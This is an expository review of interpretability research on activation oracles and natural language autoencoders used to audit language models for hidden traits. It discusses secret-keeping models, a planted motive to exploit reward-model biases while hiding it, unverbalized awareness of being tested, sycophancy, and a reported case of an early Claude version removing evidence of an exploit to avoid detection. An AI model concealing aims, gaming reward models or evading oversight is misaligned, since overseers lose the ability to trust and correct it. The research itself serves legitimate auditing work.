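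The third test was about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers found about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer when the user hinted at a preference. With the hint, its written reasoning supported the user's choice without mentioning the user. The test used 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without, and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen independent one. The oracle's AUC was 0.60 when it received the activations from the whole reply, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

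A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so that score is probably too high. Both scores are also imprecise. If each prompt supplied one answer, an AUC based on 10 examples of each kind has a standard error of about 0.13, so the oracle's score is compatible with guessing and the gap between the two methods could be due to chance.

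The researchers also looked at 2,300 points where the target was about to reconsider its reasoning and the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those a language model could have worked out from the text. In another 15 cases, they changed an earlier step so that the target reconsidered for a different reason, but kept the words at the reading point the same. The oracle gave the new reason in eight cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before that point.

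The oracle had some successes. It correctly answered 66% of 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target was changing course, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words, though that is a difference of about three questions. The oracle was also much better at predicting the tokens that came before an activation, as its training would suggest.

Its most interesting success involved steering, where researchers add a concept's direction to the target's activations. They added a "pirate" direction so weakly that the target's text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read the text did not. An oracle could therefore reveal a persistent influence on a model before it obviously affects the model's behaviour.

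The results on censored topics were harder to interpret. Qwen models have learned facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but either refuse to discuss them or give false answers. An oracle built from Qwen has learned the same facts. Its answers were as good or better without any activations as input, so a correct answer was not evidence that it had read the target's activations. Training the model as an oracle also seems to have weakened its censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends testing the oracle without activations as a standard check.

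### A better training recipe

Bauer and colleagues, also in MATS, tried to reduce the vagueness and false details by changing how the oracle for Qwen3-8B learns. They made four changes:

- They replaced the questions about system prompts with questions about the target's own reasoning.
- For text prediction, they used reasoning that the target had written instead of web pages.
- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, around 62% of the way through the target, instead of one.
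- They doubled the strength at which the program adds each activation to the oracle's prompt.

To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests. Several come from tests that the original oracles failed, including missing information, sycophancy and number prediction. Others use Taboo models, or have the oracle predict which answer the target would give if interrupted while reasoning. One of the most useful tests gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully.

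The full recipe raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions contributed the most, while the target's own text alone raised the score only to 0.274. A combined measure of avoiding false details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers more than doubled, from 0.076 to 0.205, but remained low.

Bauer and colleagues say the new oracle is marginally more capable and much more pleasant to use. They designed both the training questions and the benchmark, so the oracle may be better suited to these tests than to other tasks. Judge models scored many of the answers, and the researchers found these judges unreliable on open-ended text.

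They also dispute the finding that oracles can't detect sycophancy. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, so their answers don't show the useful information in how strongly they prefer "No". Suppose an oracle's preference for "Yes" over "No" is −1 and −2 on two sycophantic answers, and −3 and −4 on two independent ones. It answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 0.50, but it ranks both sycophantic answers above both independent ones, so its AUC is 1. In their own test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

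That doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues reported was already an AUC. The two tests also used models of different sizes, and the earlier one had few examples. If the earlier AUC was calculated from yes-or-no answers, it also wouldn't reflect how strongly the oracle preferred one answer. The later score is reasonable evidence that oracles can detect some signs of sycophancy, though some of these signs may be in the text.

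When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific tasks, the oracles consistently matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe is therefore the better choice for a known question with labelled examples, because it takes almost no compute to run. Anthropic points out that an oracle needs several passes through a language model to answer one question, which is more than it took to produce the activation. Oracles are more useful for questions without a fixed set of answers, such as why a model changed its answer. Their answers still often contain made-up details, but agreement across repeated answers can help identify guesses, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found for secret words in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*.

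### An oracle can learn to ignore a secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a suspect model's activations to make it a specialist can instead make it worse at reading them.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained separate oracles on activations from the ordinary model and from each of the copies, with the same training data for all of them. The table shows how often each kind of oracle found the secret word of a model that gives clues and whose fine-tuning consisted only of Taboo data:

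| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find other words. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about their word instead of giving clues, and the differences between the oracles were smaller on these models.

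A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector c, for "leaf", to every activation x:

v = x + c

The correct answers in the oracle's training data depend on the text and not on the secret word. Most texts aren't about leaves, so an oracle that mentions leaves whenever it detects c will usually be wrong. If h is the best way to get answers from the ordinary activations, the best way to get them from the new ones is

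g(v) = h(v − c)

The oracle learns to subtract c and answer as if the target were the ordinary model. This works well in training, but it removes the information an auditor wants to find. If the target is a "moon" model, whose activations are x + m, the same oracle still receives m and can report "moon".

In practice, the amount of "leaf" in the activations varies from token to token, so the subtraction would be incomplete. That may be why the oracle still found the word 35% of the time. According to the paper, every oracle is an adapter on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. If so, the oracles can't have inherited the target's training to keep the word secret, and the cause must be the activations they learned from.

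At layer 33 of the oracle's 36 layers, a linear probe could still identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, even though the oracle ranked the word low among its possible outputs. The probe may partly be recognising other traces of each fine-tuned model rather than the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this weakness for similar probes on the targets.

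They also removed the oracle's training from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most. These are the first layers to process the target's activation, which the program adds to the oracle at layer 18. This result fits the idea of a learned subtraction, but the researchers did not identify the exact computation.

The oracles usually remained confident when they gave the wrong word, so an auditor couldn't rely on low confidence to spot errors. The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, but the same problem could affect any explainer that learns from a model with a constant trait. Karvonen and colleagues avoided it by training on each model as it was before fine-tuning. The developer of a commercial model may have no such version if the trait emerged gradually during training.

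### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Developers usually check for this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

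An explainer might detect this silent recognition, but checking its answers requires knowing when the target has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it recognises one. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning. In the main tests, the system prompt also identified the model as a member of this family.

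The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of ordinary user requests from a dataset called WildChat. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every reported dataset. When the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, the rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%. The symbol is therefore connected to the idea of evaluation.

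The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. The comparison included linear probes and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words by estimating its average effect on the model's output. All the methods were built on the ordinary model, so they had no information about the symbol's meaning. These are the AUCs just before the model began its reasoning, for the best version of each method:

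| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| Same question, no oracle training | 0.431 | 0.196 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.362 |
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |

BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the last two benchmarks contain cues that may reveal a test. No method worked reliably on all four. The researchers chose the oracle's question format and layer by its median score on these same benchmarks, so its score of 0.632 is probably slightly too high. The model without oracle training reached 0.580 when its format was chosen as freely, so the training added little.

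The BBH scores are especially hard to interpret, because a prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The untrained model's score of 0.196 is also further from 0.5 than the oracle's 0.716. Reversing the untrained model's answers would give 0.804, but an auditor without the correct answers wouldn't know to do that.

Errors by the oracle may not fully explain the low scores, because the target may recognise a test only later, while it is reasoning. The question also presents evaluation and deployment as opposites, which is apparently not how the target treats them. Telling the target that it was in deployment left the symbol's rate on MMLU at 98.3%, while telling it that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to 0.1%.

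The symbol also covers only part of what people mean by recognising a test. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked that a question looked like an exam item, but not where the model suspected that someone was testing its intentions. An explainer that detected such suspicion perfectly could still score badly here. An explainer might also recognise a test that the target missed, since Anthropic warns that an oracle may combine clues into a conclusion the target never reached.

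### How far do planted traits stand in for natural ones?

Researchers plant traits so that they know the right answer, but planting can make a trait easier to find. Jakkli and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that narrow fine-tuning may act like steering, adding a strong and fairly constant vector to the model's activations. If so, the oracles' success with planted secrets and with the "pirate" direction may reflect the same ability. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit such traces by making 90% of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo and gender models ordinary chat. They still consider their models simpler than real ones because fine-tuning changed each in only a few ways.

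A natural trait may be active only in certain situations. If a model deceives users only when it expects to gain from it, an auditor who reads activations from a harmless prompt could find nothing. The auditor also has to think of the right question. Only someone who already knows there is a secret word would ask "What is the secret word?", and Anthropic acknowledges that oracles don't reveal answers to questions nobody asks. The game with bad advice was more realistic in this respect because the researchers only asked the oracle to describe the text, but the oracle helped to find little more than the topic.

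Planted traits can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers may train the model to conceal them. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made behaviours harder to uncover. The auditing agent sometimes benefited from access to the models' internals, but it did best with tools that generate varied prompts for the target model. A high score on one kind of planted trait therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on another, let alone on a natural one.

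The evaluation-awareness model is closer to a natural case than a secret word is, because it responds to cues that the original model already noticed, and the trait changes from prompt to prompt. Oracles did worse on it than on most of the secret-keeping games, but the tests differ in too many ways to attribute this to naturalness alone. Activations do contain the relevant information in some planted cases. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997.

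The most relevant evidence about natural behaviour in a frontier model comes from a different kind of explainer, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

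## Does training explanations to rebuild activations make them true?

Training explanations to rebuild activations makes them more informative, but it doesn't make their individual claims true. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained this way, and they have helped auditors find problems in Claude models that other methods then confirmed. However, in explanations from the public open-model NLAs, most claims about the text have no support in it, and on three open models such claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The reconstruction score can't detect these errors, because a false sentence can help rebuild the right activation as well as a true one can.

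### How an NLA learns

Explainers trained to copy labels also copy their teacher's mistakes. An NLA seems to avoid this, because its score comes from the target's activations and nobody has to know what those activations mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take an activation h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the target, and scale it to length 1. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, explains h in four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, turns these passages into a rebuilt activation ĥ.

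Training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|². Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over texts. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always answering with h̄, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

Training still starts with a teacher model, because an untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation as if it were a word. The teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the text before each activation and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the guesses. After this supervised stage, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

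The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned from Claude. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require readable English. Some early runs without the supervised start produced garbled text even though FVE increased. An NLA's style, and perhaps some of its content, therefore comes from Claude's guesses.

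### What Anthropic measured

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests with known answers, such as whether an explanation reveals traits of a user that the target could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so high scores show that explanations preserve information but not that they reveal anything hidden.

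The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each claim against the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. In one case, the NLA's explanation of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

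On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show which claims in an explanation were true. All these checks concern claims about the text. An explanation may also describe a belief or plan of the target model, which no text can confirm.

### Changing the model by editing an explanation

Causal edits give better evidence about the target. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They added the difference Δ between the two results to the target's activation:

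h′ = h + α|h|Δ/|Δ|

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment changed a word that wasn't a possible answer. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference in activations at a single token, odd numbers became more common. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public API.

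Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the model's choice but object to calling it a belief about rewards. The state could instead represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards a certain output, and the same edit would have the same effect.

### NLAs in audits of Claude

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate why. In a transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the model replied, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The same pattern appeared in transcripts with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish replies. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples with translated prompts but untranslated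 answers.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this.

The NLAs' explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any explanation referred to one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% from ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

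These figures don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand explanations would flag about 5% of transcripts. On SWE-bench, some explanations named the benchmark, which is different from suspecting that someone is testing the model's intentions. The method can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a separate grader that checked whether the model had mentioned being tested.

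Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was higher on tests than in real use, it rose and fell when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could respond the same way. The three checks are therefore stronger evidence that a relevant state exists than that the NLA describes it correctly.

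The auditing benchmark used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide this. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the biases. When agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one.

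The NLA never trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had. Its verbalizer could therefore have supplied some of the information from its own memory, as the explainers in the PersonaQA experiments did. That may be acceptable in an audit, where the aim is to find the motive by any means, but it weakens the benchmark as evidence that the NLA read the motive from the activations. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not their connection to reward models.

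Anthropic has kept using NLAs on newer models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader in Opus 4.8 when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security weakness and then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

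### How a false sentence can rebuild an activation

Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents history in general and the second Korean royal history. The text doesn't mention the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Here are two possible explanations:

| Explanation | True? | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A history text" | Yes | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| "A text that quotes the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" | No | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |

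Training would favor the false explanation because it helps the reconstructor get closer to the original activation. A true and specific explanation, such as "Korean royal history", might score even higher, but the score measures only how close the reconstruction is, not whether the explanation is true.

An NLA could in principle make every claim false without losing any accuracy. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and S a rule that swaps words, such as "football" and "rain". The new verbalizer applies S to each explanation, and the new reconstructor reverses the swap before reading it:

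R′(V′(h)) = R(S⁻¹(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activation is identical, but a person would now read "football" when the text is about rain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves from this that even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Starting with supervised training and penalizing changes in how the explainer writes make such a complete swap unlikely in practice.

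Šekrst and Geld argue that the same weakness affects ordinary explanations. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the reconstruction would be just as good if the second claim were false or missing. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original doesn't test that claim, but changing the activation and observing the model's output would.

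They also offer a different reading of Anthropic's deletion experiment, in which deleting a false claim related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim. We would expect this result if the reconstructor rewards claims for being near the right topic. True claims would then score well because they are usually the nearest to it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which researchers first trained an NLA, with supervision, on deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached almost the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal NLA, but about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an NLA's claims are true. Their truth depends heavily on the descriptions used in supervised training, even though the main training stage uses no labels.

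### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so ordinary words could take on meanings that work only between the two of them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private meanings of this kind in small artificial experiments. The texts in those experiments came from fixed templates with a few changing facts, so the correct description of every activation was known.

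Dingeto changed one claim at a time and counted the reconstructor as depending on a claim if the reconstruction clearly worsened. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor depended on some false claims. When Dingeto replaced it with an independent reconstructor, which had never trained on that verbalizer's explanations, dependence on these false claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse.

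Private codes don't seem to be the main source of errors in the released NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering them or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also tried reconstructors from other NLA families. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the original at using the explanations to recognise true descriptions. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that its explanations contain some private conventions.

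The released Qwen NLA has a different weakness. Dingeto found that its good reconstructions depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the main test missed claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be below 8%. Paraphrasing the explanations barely affected the reconstructions, but hiding the main content words ruined them. The reconstruction score seems to depend on the general topic, and many of the specific facts may not be in the activation.

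Dingeto's remedy is to train the target so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target during training and minimises

L = L_language + w L_facts

L_language is the usual error in predicting text, L_facts is the predictors' error on the chosen facts, and w sets the balance between them. In the artificial experiments, new verbalizers trained on these targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The targets became only slightly worse at predicting text.

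The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. With RECAP, about 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without it. A linear probe was more reliable, separating the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited explanations to insert falsehoods while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, but without RECAP it did no better than chance.

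RECAP covers only facts that developers choose in advance, so it wouldn't reveal an aim that nobody thought of. It also requires changing the target model, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developers maintain it. A fact can also be easy to read from the activations without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

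### Better reconstruction, more unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that further training made explanations less accurate, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As FVE rose, the explanations contained more unsupported claims and more writing errors. A combined measure of these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96.

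The explanations also became more useful. Lek and colleagues tested them on pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", where knowing the general topic isn't enough to answer "Who lent the book?" Early in training, a judge that read only the explanations got better at answering such questions. Explanations can therefore gain correct and invented details at the same time.

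The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same mixture. The judge chose the correct continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time, yet the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims. In one text, a singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble the real one, so they may have helped the reconstructor. These figures may not apply to the Claude NLAs, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of false claims.

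Lek and colleagues also identify information that the usual objective can't reward. An explanation may fit several activations, but the reconstructor has to give one answer. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between an activation h and an answer u is 2 − 2h·u. If the activations that fit the explanation have the average μ, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2|μ|

Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. Without an explanation, μ is zero and the expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right also average to zero. The error is still 2, so the explanation earns no reward even though it is true and informative.

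Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), equally close to right and up. The word "horizontal" now rules out "up", so it reduces the error. Training repeats this at many noise levels.

The table compares the released NLAs with two that Lek and colleagues trained, one by ordinary reconstruction and one as a Flow-NLA:

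| Target | NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on classification questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 77.5% |
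| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with little change in accuracy, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method rewards explanations for predicting the activation and could still favor false wording. It better tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, but this doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection.

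### Rewarding true claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tries rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 of 550 training steps on Qwen3-8B, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and with several possible continuations, then gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The program added

0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward, which made the judge's score responsible for about half the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

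Using the extra reward throughout training worked less well because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For a text about a Korean language program, it described an academic event "likely" in a university setting. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so the reward doesn't directly train the verbalizer to be truthful about the beliefs and plans that matter most in an audit.

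The researchers also built tests that resemble auditing tasks:

- **Latent knowledge.** The NLA's explanations have to reveal a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when it read the explanations than when it read the original text.
- **Misleading hints.** A symbol marks the correct answer to 30 multiple-choice questions, then a wrong answer to the last one. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, a judge uses the NLA's explanation to decide whether the hint was the cause. The researchers know the answer because they also run the question without the hint.
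- **Fabrication.** A broken tool makes a task impossible, and Qwen invents the missing information. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the information as false.

The results on latent knowledge show that an NLA can reveal information that its target fails to report. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so much of this information wasn't hidden from a stronger reader. The fabrication results varied too much between training runs to show which NLA was best.

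In another test, Qwen had to answer a math problem without writing any working, and the NLA explained its last activation before the answer. A judge checked whether any of five explanations contained a plausible method. But Qwen may not have used that method. If the verbalizer can recover the problem and the likely answer, it can name the standard method without reading any reasoning from the activation.

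Every reported score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, scores on the mathematical problems and on the period of books fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Scores for finding secret words kept rising for most of training, while those for misleading hints and authors' ages stayed flat. The researchers suggest that an explanation has limited space, so details that help the reconstructor may displace details that help an auditor. Developers who choose the version with the highest FVE may therefore miss a better one from earlier in training.

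An NLA can raise its score by copying the text instead of describing the target's reasoning. When the researchers gave an NLA the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations shared runs of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A separate reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. The finished Claude NLAs score in the same range, although the two figures come from different models.

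### Telling a true account from a close false one

An auditor often needs to choose between similar accounts of what a model is doing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this with a short true account of a conversation and several false versions that change one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A monitor reads the NLA's explanation and ranks the accounts. Its result is the gain over the same monitor with shuffled explanations:

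gain = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s is its score with the right explanation, s₀ is its score with shuffled ones, and 1 is a perfect score. If shuffled explanations give 0.5 and the right ones 0.6, the gain is 20%.

The NLA's explanations were good enough to identify a conversation but lost most of the details that separated true accounts from false ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors that used the NLA gained 58% to 74% when they only had to identify which conversation an account described. When they had to reject the close false accounts, a language model reading the explanations gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

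These accounts concerned facts that an auditor could simply read in the conversation. The paper therefore added the question of whether a hint caused the model's answer, which the conversation can't settle. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that its own flat scores on misleading hints may mean the information is missing from the activations. But in the probe test, which was similar and used other models, the information was present and the verbalizer left it out.

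### The case for reading themes

Anthropic advises auditors to read NLA explanations for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and check important findings by other methods. Many of the criticisms above concern single claims, so they are compatible with this advice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations from the last ten tokens of a text and found that true claims recurred more often than false ones. As a toy example, suppose 30% of claims are true. If true claims have a 40% chance of recurring and false ones 10%, then 63% of recurring claims are true (0.12/(0.12 + 0.07)).

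An NLA can also give the auditor a new idea. Nobody would have thought to ask an activation oracle whether Opus 4.6 represented the user as Russian, and the question might have prompted a false "yes". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. The researchers gave NLAs the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of its original version. The explanations revealed the word for most of the models, and training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training.

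Repetition is weaker evidence when errors share a cause. Activations at neighboring tokens contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer explains them all, so it can repeat a mistake. The evidence that true claims recur covers only claims about the text, and nobody has shown that recurring claims about a model's beliefs or plans are more often true.

Confirmation by other methods is much stronger evidence, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it is hardest to get where auditors need it most. The researchers could test the theory about Russian replies by looking for a particular kind of faulty training data. There may be nothing so easy to check when an auditor suspects that a model is hiding an aim. Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to test such claims. An auditor would change the part of the explanation that describes the aim and see whether the rebuilt activation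 changes. If it does, the auditor would add the difference to the target and observe how the target behaves. If it doesn't, a good reconstruction score doesn't support that part of the explanation.

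## How can an explainer be tested before anyone relies on it?

Researchers test an explainer by measuring how often it is right in cases where they know the truth, and by determining whether its accuracy comes from the target's activations. This is different from checking a single answer, which requires evidence in the target that the answer is true. So far, the test results have mostly lowered expectations. Three kinds of tool did not help predict how edits to ordinary prompts would change a model's behavior, and the confidence an oracle states in words is useless. An explainer with a moderate error rate can still help an auditor decide where to look first, but showing that a model has no hidden problems requires a much more accurate one.

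### Controls for the tool

An explainer can get a high score for several wrong reasons, and no single control rules them all out:

| Control | What the tester does | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Asks the same question without any input from the target | The explainer answers from its own knowledge or from hints in the question |
| Text only | Gives a language model the target's text instead of its activations | The activations add nothing to the text |
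| Swapped activations | Inserts activations from a different input | The answer is so generic that it fits many inputs |
| Identical tokens | Compares the same words in different internal states | The explainer recovers the words and ignores the state |
| Held-out families | Removes every example of one kind of concept from the training data | The explainer only recognizes close relatives of its training examples |
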